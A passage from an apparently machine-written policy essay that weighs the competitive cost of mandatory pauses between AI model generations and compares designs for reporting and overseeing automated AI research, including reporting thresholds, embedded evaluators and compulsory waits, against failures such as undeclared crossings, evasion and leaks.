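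Suppose an American developer built two generations a year and each new model doubled the speed of research. During a 90-day wait, research would run at half the speed the new model allowed, so each wait would set the developer back about 45 days, or 90 days a year. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a lead of six to 12 months would last roughly two to four years. A 14-day wait would set the developer back only two weeks a year.

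Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on what people do with the time and on how else the United States can keep its lead. Amodei combines his proposal with tighter controls on chip exports, and thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's earlier plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. An agreement for both countries to wait would answer the objection, but those reactions suggest it would be hard to reach.

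The objection is much weaker against designs that only provide information. Quarterly figures, earlier notices and evaluators take some staff time but do not require a company to stop work. If the information leaks, however, it can still hurt the company's competitive position.

### How the designs compare

Governments have hardly tried these designs on automated AI research, so the comparison depends more on argument than on results.

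| Design | Failures it reduces | Failures it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous reporting of many measures | Undeclared crossings, because reports are due anyway; evasion by small steps; disbelief after false alarms | Leaks, because sensitive figures arrive often; misunderstanding, unless analysts turn the figures into a clear warning level |
| A lower reporting threshold | Undeclared crossings, because an error or delay leaves more time | Disbelief, because notices are more frequent; leaks, for the same reason. Evasion moves to the lower threshold |
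| A reversed burden of proof | Undeclared crossings, because doubt counts against the developer | Disbelief, through more false alarms; evasion through weak tests; misunderstanding, if "not ruled out" becomes permanent |
| Embedded evaluators | Undeclared crossings and evasion, because outsiders see internal models; disbelief, through independent confirmation; misunderstanding, if evaluators brief officials | Leaks, slightly, because more people know the company's secrets |
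| A compulsory wait | Undeclared crossings, disbelief and misunderstanding, because the first wait applies whatever anyone declares or believes | Evasion, through the definitions of a covered model and of safety work |
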